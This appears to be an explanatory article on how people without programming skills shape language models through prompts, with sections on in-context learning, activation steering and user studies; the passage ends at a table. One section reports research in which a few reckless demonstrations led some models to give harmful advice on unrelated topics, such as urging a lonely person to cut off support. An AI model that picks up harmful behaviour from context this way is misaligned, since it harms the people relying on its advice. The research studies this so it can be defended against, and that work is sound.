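# How people without programming skills shape AI models through prompts, and what this means for evaluation and control

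## What can someone change by writing in the context window?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Engineers can change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters the program itself. Anyone else can change its behaviour by giving it different text, such as an instruction, a description of a character, a few worked examples or a document. Text given to a model to get a certain behaviour is called a prompt, and writing one requires no code or access to the model's internals. Designers, teachers, clinicians and people with no technical role now shape models this way, some for their own use and some for thousands of other people.

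### Tokens, weights and the context window

Before a model can process a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several; in English a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The model then computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. A one-paragraph answer takes perhaps a hundred rounds. The randomness is one reason the same prompt can give different answers on different attempts. Users notice this variation early, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point it out in *How to Ask the AI*, a survey for non-specialists.

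The probabilities depend on the weights and on the context window. The weights are the numbers inside the model, billions of them, that training sets. The context window is all the text the model can take into account when it produces its next words. In symbols, the model computes

p(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens in the window and θ stands for the weights. Training changes θ. A prompt changes the x's and leaves θ exactly as it was.

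The weights amount to a rule for turning text into probabilities, so different text gives different probabilities. If the word "mummy" follows a paragraph about bedtime, a well-trained model gives high probability to continuations about a mother. After a paragraph about the Nile, the same weights favour continuations about linen and tombs. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for changes in behaviour that come from examples or other text in the window while the weights stay fixed. They still disagree about how the network produces these changes.

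TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a tutorial that relays OpenAI's documentation, lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens for each of three current OpenAI models. That is roughly 800,000 English words, more than all of *War and Peace*. OpenAI charges by the token and doubles the input rate once a request passes 272,000 tokens. A conversation does not change the model's weights, and text that drops out of the window stops having any effect.

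The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which changes the weights of an existing model through further training. A team collects example requests with the answers it wants, and a training program adjusts the weights to make such answers more probable. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on ten thousand discharge letters would get a new version that tends to write such letters with little or no instruction in the window. Fine-tuning takes data, money and some engineering, and the changes apply only to that model. According to TecAdmin, fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 stop working on 11 December 2026, the day OpenAI shuts down the underlying model. A prompt is only text, so it can be reused with another model, but it may not have the same effect. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites a test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84% of the answers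 right, while the June 2023 version got only 51% right on the same task.

### What fills the window, and who writes it

A user sees a box with a question in it, but the model's context window usually contains much more. Software assembles these contents anew for each answer from text by several writers.

| Text in the window | Who writes it | In a museum's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions placed before the conversation | The developer of the model, the company that deploys it, or the maker of a custom chatbot | The exhibition designer's rules for the guide |
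| Custom instructions: one user's standing preferences | The user, once, on a settings page | A parent's note that her son is still learning English |
| Demonstrations: sample requests with the wanted answers | Whoever writes the prompt | Two children's questions with good replies |
| Uploaded documents | Any author at all; the maker or the user adds them | The curator's list of objects |
| Stored memories: notes from earlier conversations | Usually the model, or the software around it | A note that this visitor liked the wrapped cats |
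| Tool results: what a search or a database returns | Whoever wrote the web page or the record | Today's opening hours |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The user and the model | The child's first six questions and the replies |

The system prompt has the widest reach because the same text precedes every conversation. Dingler reports that in May 2025, a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, pushed politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations.

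Documents and tool results may contain text from people whom neither the maker nor the user knows. This text enters the same context window as the maker's rules, so developers train models to give some sources priority over others. The model's own replies also become part of the context. If the guide gets a date wrong in its second answer, the model predicts the tenth from text that includes the wrong date.

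### A museum guide for children

Suppose an exhibition designer wants a chatbot for the Ancient Egypt gallery. She writes no code. She types this system prompt:

> You are the guide to the museum's Ancient Egypt gallery. Your visitors are children aged seven to ten. Answer in no more than three short sentences, using words a seven-year-old knows. Be honest about death without making it frightening. Talk only about the objects in this gallery. End each answer with one thing the child can look for. Never ask for a child's name, school or address. If a child sounds lost or upset, send them to a member of staff in a red shirt.

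A child in front of a painted coffin types, "Is there a dead person in there?" The answers that follow are illustrative and don't come from recorded sessions with a model.

With no prompt, the context window holds only the child's question, which doesn't mention a museum, a coffin or a child. The model might answer, "I can't see what you are looking at. If it is a coffin or sarcophagus, it may contain human remains, although museums often display empty coffins or replicas. The label beside the case should tell you." This answer is sensible and correct, but it is written for an adult.

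With the designer's instructions, the answer might become, "Yes, there is. Long ago, people in Egypt wrapped a dead person in cloth to keep the body safe. Can you find the painted eyes on the coffin?" The length, vocabulary and closing task all follow from her instructions.

She then adds two demonstrations below the rules. One pairs a question about a wrapped cat with the reply "It's a cat, wrapped up snug like a baby in a blanket. People here loved their cats and wanted to look after them for ever. Look for the two pointed ears." The other pairs a question about gold with "It is real gold, but thinner than the foil on a chocolate coin. Look for the place where it has worn away." The model might then answer the coffin question with "Yes, tucked up in cloth like you in a sleeping bag. They died a very long time ago, and their family wanted to keep them safe. Look for the painted eyes."

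She never wrote a rule about comparisons with everyday things. The model picked them up from the two samples, along with the fixed phrase "Look for", whether she wanted that or not. The sleeping bag comparison might also frighten a nervous seven-year-old before a sleepover, and her rule against frightening answers didn't prevent it.

A worse problem arises if the coffin is empty because the museum moved the body into storage years ago. Nothing in the context window contained that fact, so both of the charming answers are false, and only the dull answer that the model gave without any prompt was accurate. If the designer uploads the curator's object list, which records the coffin as empty, the model can use it to answer "Not any more". In this example, instructions and demonstrations mostly shaped the manner of the answers, and the facts about the gallery had to come from a document.

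Zhang and colleagues give a milder example of the same contrast. If a user asks only about the best time to visit Paris, the model may give a hasty, general answer. If the user also asks the model to act as a travel guide and mentions that they love travelling in the off-season, the answer is more likely to be useful to them.

### How prompting opened to non-programmers

Dingler traces the practice to Brown and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who presented GPT-3 in 2020. They gave the model a description of a task, often with a few examples, followed by a new case, and let it continue the text. This "few-shot" method could approach the results of fine-tuning without any training for the task. By 2021, Reynolds and McDonell described prompting as programming in natural language.

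GPT-3 was still awkward for a layperson because it continued text. It might well follow a question with more questions, so users had to phrase a request in a way that made the answer they wanted its natural continuation. Developers then trained models further on requests with good answers and on people's ratings of answers, so that people could simply ask for what they wanted. The best-known product of that work is ChatGPT, released in 2022.

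In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, which took programming to build. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* (2023) describes how the company steered plugin developers later that year towards "GPTs", custom versions of ChatGPT that a person sets up by chatting, with their own instructions and reference files. Developers complained that GPTs could do less than plugins, but people who couldn't program could now make them. Users created over 3 million within two months, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*.

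OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* announces the retirement of custom GPTs on all ChatGPT plans, and Gestión's *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre* gives the date as 11 December 2026. The replacements are called plugins but have little in common with the plugins of 2023. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) explains that a GPT's instructions become a "skill", a reusable piece that the general chatbot loads when a task needs it. Anthropic's Claude also has skills, which can hold procedures, examples, reference files and scripts. A maker can download a new plugin as a ZIP file and send it to a colleague. The maker's instructions may carry over unchanged, but the software around them is different. Gestión reports that OpenAI warns that a migrated chatbot may work differently from the original and advises makers to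 try it on their usual tasks.

Written instructions also direct agents, systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* describes a product for automating recurring jobs. The user explains the job or uploads a file about it, and ChatGPT works out the steps, connects the tools and tests the result. A badly worded line in such a file can cause the agent to send an email or open a purchase request by mistake, whereas a chatbot would have written a poor paragraph.

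### Four groups of non-programmers

Casual users are by far the largest group. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. They write mostly for themselves, one request at a time, and can rephrase if they don't like an answer. Some of the shaping no longer involves writing. ChatGPT users can set warmth, enthusiasm and conciseness from a menu, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

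Makers of custom chatbots write standing instructions, often for chatbots that other people will use. Their number is hard to establish because companies tend to publish counts of chatbots or users, not makers. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) provides the best figure, from a platform where people build characters for others to talk to. The study collected 2.1 million English-language chatbot greetings, written by around 1 million users, between July 2024 and January 2025. The crawl covered only this platform and followed links from user to user starting at the front page, so the figure, now nearly two years old, is better read as a rough minimum for public makers there than as a worldwide estimate.

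Most of these makers write very little. The median user in the sample had created two characters. Every character made through the site's quick route needs a greeting, the opening line that sets the scene for both the user and the model, but only 4% had a full definition, a field where makers can describe a persona in up to 32,000 characters of text. Workplaces show a similar gap between making a chatbot and using it regularly. Staff at the Spanish bank BBVA had created more than 20,000 custom GPTs, about 4,000 of which were used frequently, according to OpenAI's *How BBVA is scaling AI from pilot to practice across the org* (2025).

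Product designers write prompts for shipped products, in which the wording is one part among many. Dingler's example is a customer-support agent with separate prompts for routing a query, answering from retrieved documents, choosing a tool, checking safety and summarising. Customers cannot see these prompts or fix them when they fail.

Domain experts in development teams may not write the final prompt. A nurse or a tax adviser supplies the demonstrations, says what a good answer contains, and checks outputs for mistakes that an engineer would miss. In the museum, the curator has this role and knows, for example, that the coffin is empty. The groups overlap. The exhibition designer counts as a maker of a custom chatbot while she works alone, and as a product designer once the museum hires a firm to put her guide on tablets.

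### Evaluation and control

Evaluation here means measuring how a system behaves over a stated set of inputs, against stated criteria. The system includes both the weights and everything in the context window, so a score for the model alone does not show how well the museum guide will perform. Typing one question and liking the answer is not an evaluation; Dingler sums up that habit as "It worked on my input". An evaluation of the guide might use two hundred questions that real children have asked, run each five times, and have the curator and a primary-school teacher score the answers for accuracy, length and tone.

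Control means getting the intended behaviour and preventing unwanted behaviour across the conditions a system will meet. The same instruction can produce both kinds of behaviour. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a study of people who design their own chatbots, gives the example of a prompt to "be supportive", which might also yield a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea. Control also has to hold as conditions change. The museum guide will meet a bored school party trying to make it swear and a child who keeps talking to it for an hour, and some day the old prompt will run on a new model. An evaluation gives evidence about control only to the extent that its questions resemble what the children will actually type.

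## Why does text in the context window change what a model does?

Text in the context window changes what a model does because the model's probabilities depend on that text. It is harder to explain why the text changes the output in a particular way. In the museum example, two sample answers led the guide to compare a coffin with a sleeping bag, though nobody had trained the model for that gallery. Researchers explain this partly by describing the behaviour, which resembles working out what kind of text one is reading, and partly by tracing signals inside the network. The effect of a plain instruction also depends on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

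### Working out what kind of text it is

Most documents remain the same type of document throughout, so to predict the next word well, a model has to infer that type from the preceding words. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that models use the same skill when a prompt contains demonstrations. In the paper's example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". Few real documents read like this, since a biography normally goes on from nationality to occupation and not to another person. But the lines share a pattern, name followed by nationality, that appears in many biographies. A model that has identified the pattern continues with "Polish".

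Xie and colleagues call such a hidden pattern a concept. Written as a sum over all the concepts that the model could have picked up in training, their proposal is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The model's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions based on each concept, where each weight is the probability of that concept given the prompt. As demonstrations accumulate, the weight of one concept approaches 1 and the others approach 0. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

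Suppose a designer wants a model to do something unusual, such as answer in rhyme, and the odds that it does so unprompted are 1 to 99. Suppose also that a rhyming demonstration is three times as likely to appear in a text where all the answers rhyme as in one where they don't have to. Each demonstration in the prompt then triples the odds that the model will answer in rhyme.

| Demonstrations | Odds | Probability of the behaviour |
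|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

Each demonstration provides the same amount of evidence, but the first raises the chance of a rhyme by two percentage points and the fifth raises it by 26. A designer who stops at two demonstrations sees a rhyme about once in twelve tries and may give up just before the prompt would have started to work. If she is testing for a behaviour she fears, she could conclude from the same test that the prompt is safe.

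Xie and colleagues supported the idea with a proof and an experiment. The proof assumes that simple random processes generate all the training text, that the model has learned that text perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in training. Under these assumptions, enough demonstrations reduce the model's error to the minimum possible, provided that each one carries more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format obscures. For the experiment, they built a small artificial language of this kind and trained networks on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, and the ability to learn from them depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. Larger networks also learned better from demonstrations than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

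Real models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. In the table, the order of the demonstrations makes no difference, because three times three is nine in either order, but real models' answers do change with the order. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistical forecasting, describes a more formal objection. A Bayesian who is about to see more examples of the same kind should expect their forecast to stay the same on average, because if they expected it to shift, they should already have adjusted it. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and researchers in 2024 reported that language models violate it. The inference account is therefore safer as a rough description of how behaviour shifts than as a claim about what the network computes.

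### Demonstrations and steering in one formula

If it is a description, it can at least be a precise one. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of the odds calculation to real models. They combined demonstrations with activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs and leaves both the weights and the prompt alone. In the method they used, researchers record the signals for texts that show a trait and for texts that don't, subtract one average from the other, and add the difference back in at a chosen strength. Their formula is

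log odds of the behaviour = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any demonstration, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ is the weight of the first one. The exponent α sets how fast later demonstrations lose value. The steering has strength m and effect a per unit of strength. The table above shows the special case with no steering and no loss of value, where b is the natural logarithm of 1/99 (about −4.6), γ is the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.1), and α is zero.

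In real models, evidence adds up more slowly than in that simple sum, so α is above zero. If α is 0.5, for illustration, and the other numbers stay the same, five demonstrations raise the probability of the behaviour to only 11%, and it takes eighteen to pass even odds. Steering changes the starting odds. A push that multiplies them by nine has the same effect as starting from 1 to 11, so the behaviour passes even odds at the fifth demonstration instead of the eighteenth. A small push on the signals can therefore replace a lot of text, or make the behaviour likely under a prompt that used to be harmless.

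Most of the tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers showed it up to 128 demonstrations whose answers fitted a persona (a set character and manner), then asked whether it would make various statements. The five personas included a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. For steering strengths that weren't used to fit the formula, its predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average. Its predictions of how many demonstrations it would take for the persona to become dominant correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97.

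Those figures are a little less impressive than they look, because a formula with four adjustable constants will fit many S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted it to averages over many prompts, for behaviours that reduce to yes or no. Still, the results show that demonstrations and steering add up in log odds, and that the tipping point can be predicted once the constants have been measured for that model and behaviour. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

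Zhu and Zhu (2026) prove in *One Token Can Be Enough* that, under certain conditions, steering a model by changing the internal signals of one existing token can have exactly the same effect on a component of the network as adding a token to the prompt. The proof covers a single component with everything around it held fixed, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent in a whole model. In their experiments on four models and five tasks, steering only at the start of an answer often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, presumably because the early words become part of the text that the model continues.

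### What happens inside the network

The inference account does not describe the parts of the model that carry out the inference. Current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies information from those with high weights. A model has hundreds or thousands of these heads. Researchers find out what a head does by disabling it or by transplanting its output from one prompt into another.

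The best-known result concerns induction heads. If "Amenhotep" followed "Pharaoh" earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Amenhotep" more likely when "Pharaoh" appears again. This takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each token with the one before it, and the second finds the token marked "Pharaoh" and copies it. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. Induction heads are probably part of why the museum guide picked up the fixed phrase "Look for" from its samples.

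Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. They studied 34 transformers during training and disabled heads more than 50,000 times. The heads formed at the same early point in training at which the models suddenly became better at using their context, and a design change that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the models improved. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers rated it as weaker.

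A rival explanation comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), which found that a model often compresses a set of demonstrations into a single list of numbers, the task vector, and then applies it to the new question. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads. When they inserted this vector into the model as it processed a prompt with no demonstrations, the model still carried out the task. A task vector would explain how a model applies a rule to a case unlike any of the demonstrations, which plain copying can't explain.

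To decide between the two, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) disabled each kind of head in twelve models with up to 7 billion weights. Accuracy on tasks set by ten demonstrations depended mainly on the function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads stayed in place. The earlier work had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and on that measure induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. Some heads started out as induction heads and became function-vector heads during training, so the two kinds are hard to separate.

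Induction heads do seem essential where the task is to continue a sequence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), two small models did no better than chance on artificial sequences once these heads were disabled, though a model with 3 billion weights still did. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) cites a proof that a task vector can express only a narrow class of rules if the network simply adds it in.

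Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer the most complete account so far, for one simple task. They gave three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, a dozen sentences followed by made-up labels ("foo" for pleasant sentences, "bar" for complaints), then asked for the label of a new sentence. About twenty attention heads write the type of each sentence into the label that follows it. At the new sentence, about ninety heads match its type against the stored types and copy the corresponding label. A signal that some label has occurred twice switches this lookup on. About two dozen other heads work against the most recent label, which the model would otherwise favor. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) also found heads in other models that oppose the correct answer.

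As a control, Gao and Gao tested how selective the memory is by replacing the sentence in one of six demonstrations. A sentence of the opposite type shifted the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18, while a different sentence of the same type and length shifted them by 8%. They also found that each of the ninety matching heads gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so this attention is split further as demonstrations are added. That may be one reason why later demonstrations count for less in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, but this is only a guess.

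The made-up labels also complicate the inference account. No training text can have taught a model that "foo" means a pleasant evening, so the model can't simply have selected a concept it already had. A defender could reply that the concept is more abstract, something like "a list that tags sentences by type", and that the model fills in the tags from the prompt. In that case, the lookup that Gao and Gao describe is one way to carry out the inference.

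Another proposal is that the network in effect trains a small model on the demonstrations as it processes them. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in whatever direction reduces the error. For example, the small model could be the rule y = w × x, with w starting at zero and two demonstrations, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 sets w to 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2, so the rule predicts 6 for a new input of 3. Multiplying each demonstration's answer by the product of its input and the new input, then adding the results and scaling by 0.2, gives the same prediction: 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6. A simplified attention head computes this kind of weighted sum, so a layer of attention can reproduce a training step while the network's weights stay fixed.

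Researchers call this implicit optimisation. *AutoElicit* describes experiments in which networks trained to learn from examples made predictions very close to those of gradient descent. This is weak evidence that the networks use a similar method, because many procedures can produce the same predictions. A network trained on number problems may also work differently from one trained on the web. The heads that Gao and Gao traced look up a stored label rather than measuring an error and correcting for it. Implicit optimisation is still a good explanation of how a network with fixed weights could learn something new from its context, but whether it explains what chatbots do is disputed.

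### Why a bare command works

The prompts discussed so far consist of examples, but most people just type what they want. Instruction training, the step that led from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, makes carrying out a request the most likely way for a model to continue it. In the formula, this training changes the starting point b, so people no longer have to add demonstrations to an instruction to establish that there is a task.

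This kind of training also lowers the odds of replies developers don't want. Bigelow and colleagues chose some of their personas because the training suppresses them, but 128 or fewer demonstrations were still enough to bring them out.

An instruction can affect how a model does a task as well as tell it which task to do. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave three small instruction-trained models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models judged the same pairs differently depending on whether the wording of the task emphasized support, conflict or missing information. In a fact-checking task, the wording also changed which evidence the models picked out. The designer's instruction to "be honest about death without making it frightening" presumably works in a similar way,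 by changing what counts as a good answer to the child's question.

Instruction training seems to build on mechanisms the model already had. Gao and Gao found that the attention heads that look up labels before instruction training still do so afterwards. But they did not examine instructions themselves, and research on the mechanism has focused on demonstrations. It is much less clear how a single sentence such as "use words a seven-year-old knows" affects the model, even though non-programmers mostly write prompts of this kind.

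### Broad aims and exact wording

How well the two kinds of prompt work may depend on how specific the target is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested targets from personality, sentiment and language style at three levels of detail. At the broadest level, the target might be enthusiasm. The middle level specifies how to express it, such as through celebratory emphasis, and the finest level requires an exact sign of it, such as the word "hooray". They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria) gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for matching the target, following the user's request and fluency. The combined score is low if any of the three is low.

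Prompts scored around 3 at every level. Steering, which pushes on the model's internal signals, matched them for broad aims but then fell behind. One common steering method dropped from close to 3 at the broadest level to below 0.1 at the finest, and the best one fell from about 3 to below 2. The paper's main finding, that control gets worse as targets become finer, therefore applies mostly to steering. This is good news for a designer who wants every answer to end with "Look for", because a written rule can specify those exact words, while steering apparently can't single them out.

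Demonstrations helped only modestly. Adding three to an instruction raised the average score across all targets from 2.90 to 3.35 for Llama, from 2.90 to 3.24 for Qwen, and from 3.10 to 3.12 for Gemma. Xu and colleagues also tried up to sixteen demonstrations on some of the targets. For broad and intermediate targets, the first few brought most of the gain. For exact wording, additional demonstrations were usually less useful and could lower the score, perhaps because the model also copies their accidental features.

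This early levelling-off is compatible with the tipping points that Bigelow and colleagues found after dozens of demonstrations. They picked behaviours that were unlikely at first, whereas Xu and colleagues had already asked for the behaviour in plain words, which puts the model on the flat upper part of the curve, where further samples add little. Xu and colleagues tested single questions with one target at a time, but a real system prompt, like the one for the museum guide, contains half a dozen instructions.

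### When bad examples spread

If a model infers from its demonstrations what kind of speaker is answering, they could affect its answers on very different subjects. Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that a few examples of bad advice on one narrow subject led models to give harmful or callous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment and had first seen it in models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, but Afonin and colleagues produced it through the context window alone. They explained it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context.

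Any text in the window might have such an effect, or only text that the model treats as an example to follow. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities by presenting sets of eight harmful answers, about reckless investments or extreme sports, in two ways. In one, the answers appeared as earlier replies, with the next reply left open. In the other, they appeared word for word as extracts from documents to consult. The researchers then asked 64 questions, most of them about other things, and a model judge marked each reply as misaligned or not. They repeated the comparison with ten different sets of answers for each of the two subjects.

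In Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, presenting reckless answers as behaviour to continue raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The rate stayed below 1% when the same text was presented as documents. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left out every question close to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, when asked about loneliness after a move abroad, the model recommended cutting off the person's existing support if it had seen the answers as behaviour to continue, but suggested learning the language gradually and finding a community if it had seen them as documents. Human raters who didn't know which version had produced a reply confirmed the difference.

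Further tests showed that the effect depends on both harmful text and an invitation to continue it. When Liu and colleagues added a request to continue in the manner of the documents, the rate of misaligned replies for the finance material rose from zero to 68%. The same request attached to sensible advice of equal length produced no misaligned replies. A system prompt that described the material as untrusted evidence reduced rates of 40 to 56% to zero, though the researchers did not test attacks designed to get around such a notice.

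The inference account explains most of this. Eight reckless replies are evidence that the character replying is reckless, whereas reckless extracts are evidence only about what the documents contain. A reckless character gives reckless advice on loneliness too. But the account doesn't predict that the effect in Gemini would be strongest with two to eight examples and weaken with more, as refusals became more common, because in the simple sum, more evidence for a behaviour never makes it less likely.

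The effect does not appear in every model. Grok 4.1 showed gaps of about 11 points for finance and 12.5 for false beliefs, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Grok, unlike Gemini, also distinguished between sources. When asked to continue the pattern, it often did so if the harmful text was in its own earlier replies, but hardly ever if a tool had returned the text. Differences in training are the most likely reason, though the study doesn't establish which differences. For someone building a chatbot, this means a pasted transcript of old conversations can act as a set of demonstrations even if she meant it as background reading, depending on the model she uses.

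## How well do people without programming skills steer a model?

Most people can get a model to do roughly what they want when they can correct it as they go. The museum's exhibition designer has a harder task, because her instructions have to work for children she will never meet. Researchers have studied parts of both tasks, with participants ranging from online volunteers to engineering students. Their success seems to depend a good deal on how easily they could see that something had gone wrong.

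### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

The best-known early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), dates from the time of GPT-3. The researchers watched ten people without expertise in AI try to improve a chatbot that talks an amateur cook through a recipe. Participants used BotDesigner, a prototype the researchers had built to study how people behave with it. They could edit the chatbot's instructions in plain English, chat with the result, and test a new version on earlier conversations that had gone badly.

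The tool made systematic testing possible, but the participants mostly relied on hunches. They would notice an awkward reply, add a sentence to the prompt, try it and move on. If the next reply was better, they tended to treat the problem as solved. If it wasn't, they tended to decide that the model couldn't do what they wanted. Either way, they drew a general conclusion from a single output, even though a model's replies are partly random.

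Other mistakes came from participants' experience of instructing people. They phrased instructions as polite requests and expected to have to give each one only once. They were also reluctant to write sample dialogues, although these were among the more reliable ways to get a behaviour out of GPT-3. This reluctance is understandable, since a colleague asked to be funny doesn't need to see sample jokes.

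A study of ten people using one model that is now long out of date can't show how common these mistakes are. It does suggest what later studies should look for, especially which difficulties came from the model and which from its users.

### What newer models have fixed

Instruction training has made models much better at following plain requests, with or without a "please". People's reluctance to write examples probably matters less now too, since Xu and colleagues found that adding three examples to a clear instruction improved results only modestly.

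Judging a prompt by one reply has, if anything, become riskier, because better models fail less often. If a chatbot fails in a share f of its conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In three tries, a designer has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects half of all conversations, but only a 6% chance of seeing one that affects one in fifty. The designer would need 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. A museum guide with that fault and two hundred young visitors a day would fail about four of them.

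People have also changed how they write prompts. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English-language prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share publicly. Two language models labelled the prompts, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who would have typed "translate this to English" in 2023 might type only "to English" in 2025, or paste in a text with no instruction.

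Part of the drop comes from later turns in a conversation, where "try again" is enough and which made up more of the 2025 sample. But the share also fell among opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Polite and conversational phrases became rarer too, falling from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests. Users seem to be dropping the manners of human conversation while relying more on the model to fill in what they leave out, as a human listener would.

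Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users have learned how much a model can infer. The data are consistent with that explanation but can't establish it. ChatGPT gained many users between the two dates, so the later prompts may come from different people, and shared conversations may differ from private ones. The researchers also didn't measure whether the shorter requests got worse answers. In contrast, requests became more explicit in a preliminary sample from an online forum where people exchange prompting advice.

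Leaving out information does little harm in a chat, where the user can see and correct the model's wrong guesses. It is more dangerous in a system prompt, because the person who wrote the prompt isn't there to correct them.

### How much users contribute when a model improves

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models now infer so much that people's own efforts at prompting hardly matter. In two experiments, 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. They used image generators, so the results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

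In the first experiment, run in December 2023, each participant saw a target picture and had 25 minutes to reproduce it as closely as possible, using at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly gave each person DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote the prompts. Everyone earned $4, and those whose best picture ranked in the top fifth earned $8 more. The software handled each prompt separately, so participants could not correct an earlier image with a prompt like "make it darker".

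To score the prompts, the researchers generated ten images from each one and compared them with the target using CLIP, a network that turns similar images into similar lists of numbers. Participants using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2. They also wrote 24% longer prompts, although nobody had told them which model they were using.

The higher score could come from the better model or from the better prompts. To separate the two, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. With Q for average quality, and "old" and "new" for the two models and the prompts people wrote for them, the calculation is

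total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

Switching from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 with the same prompts added 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The changes people made to their prompts for the new model added another 0.0079, or 48%. The prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no clear benefit when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only with a model that could use it.

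"About half" is a loose estimate. The p-value for the second bracket was 0.024, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if changed prompts had no real effect. That implies a plausible range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015 for the gain from changed prompts, or from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths of the total gain.

The second experiment, in mid-2025, had no target picture. Participants designed a logo for an invented organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley on its beer labels. A model then made nearly 21 million comparisons between pairs of logos, each time picking the one that fit the description better. Participants using DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25% longer, but this time the extra words made little difference.

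| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
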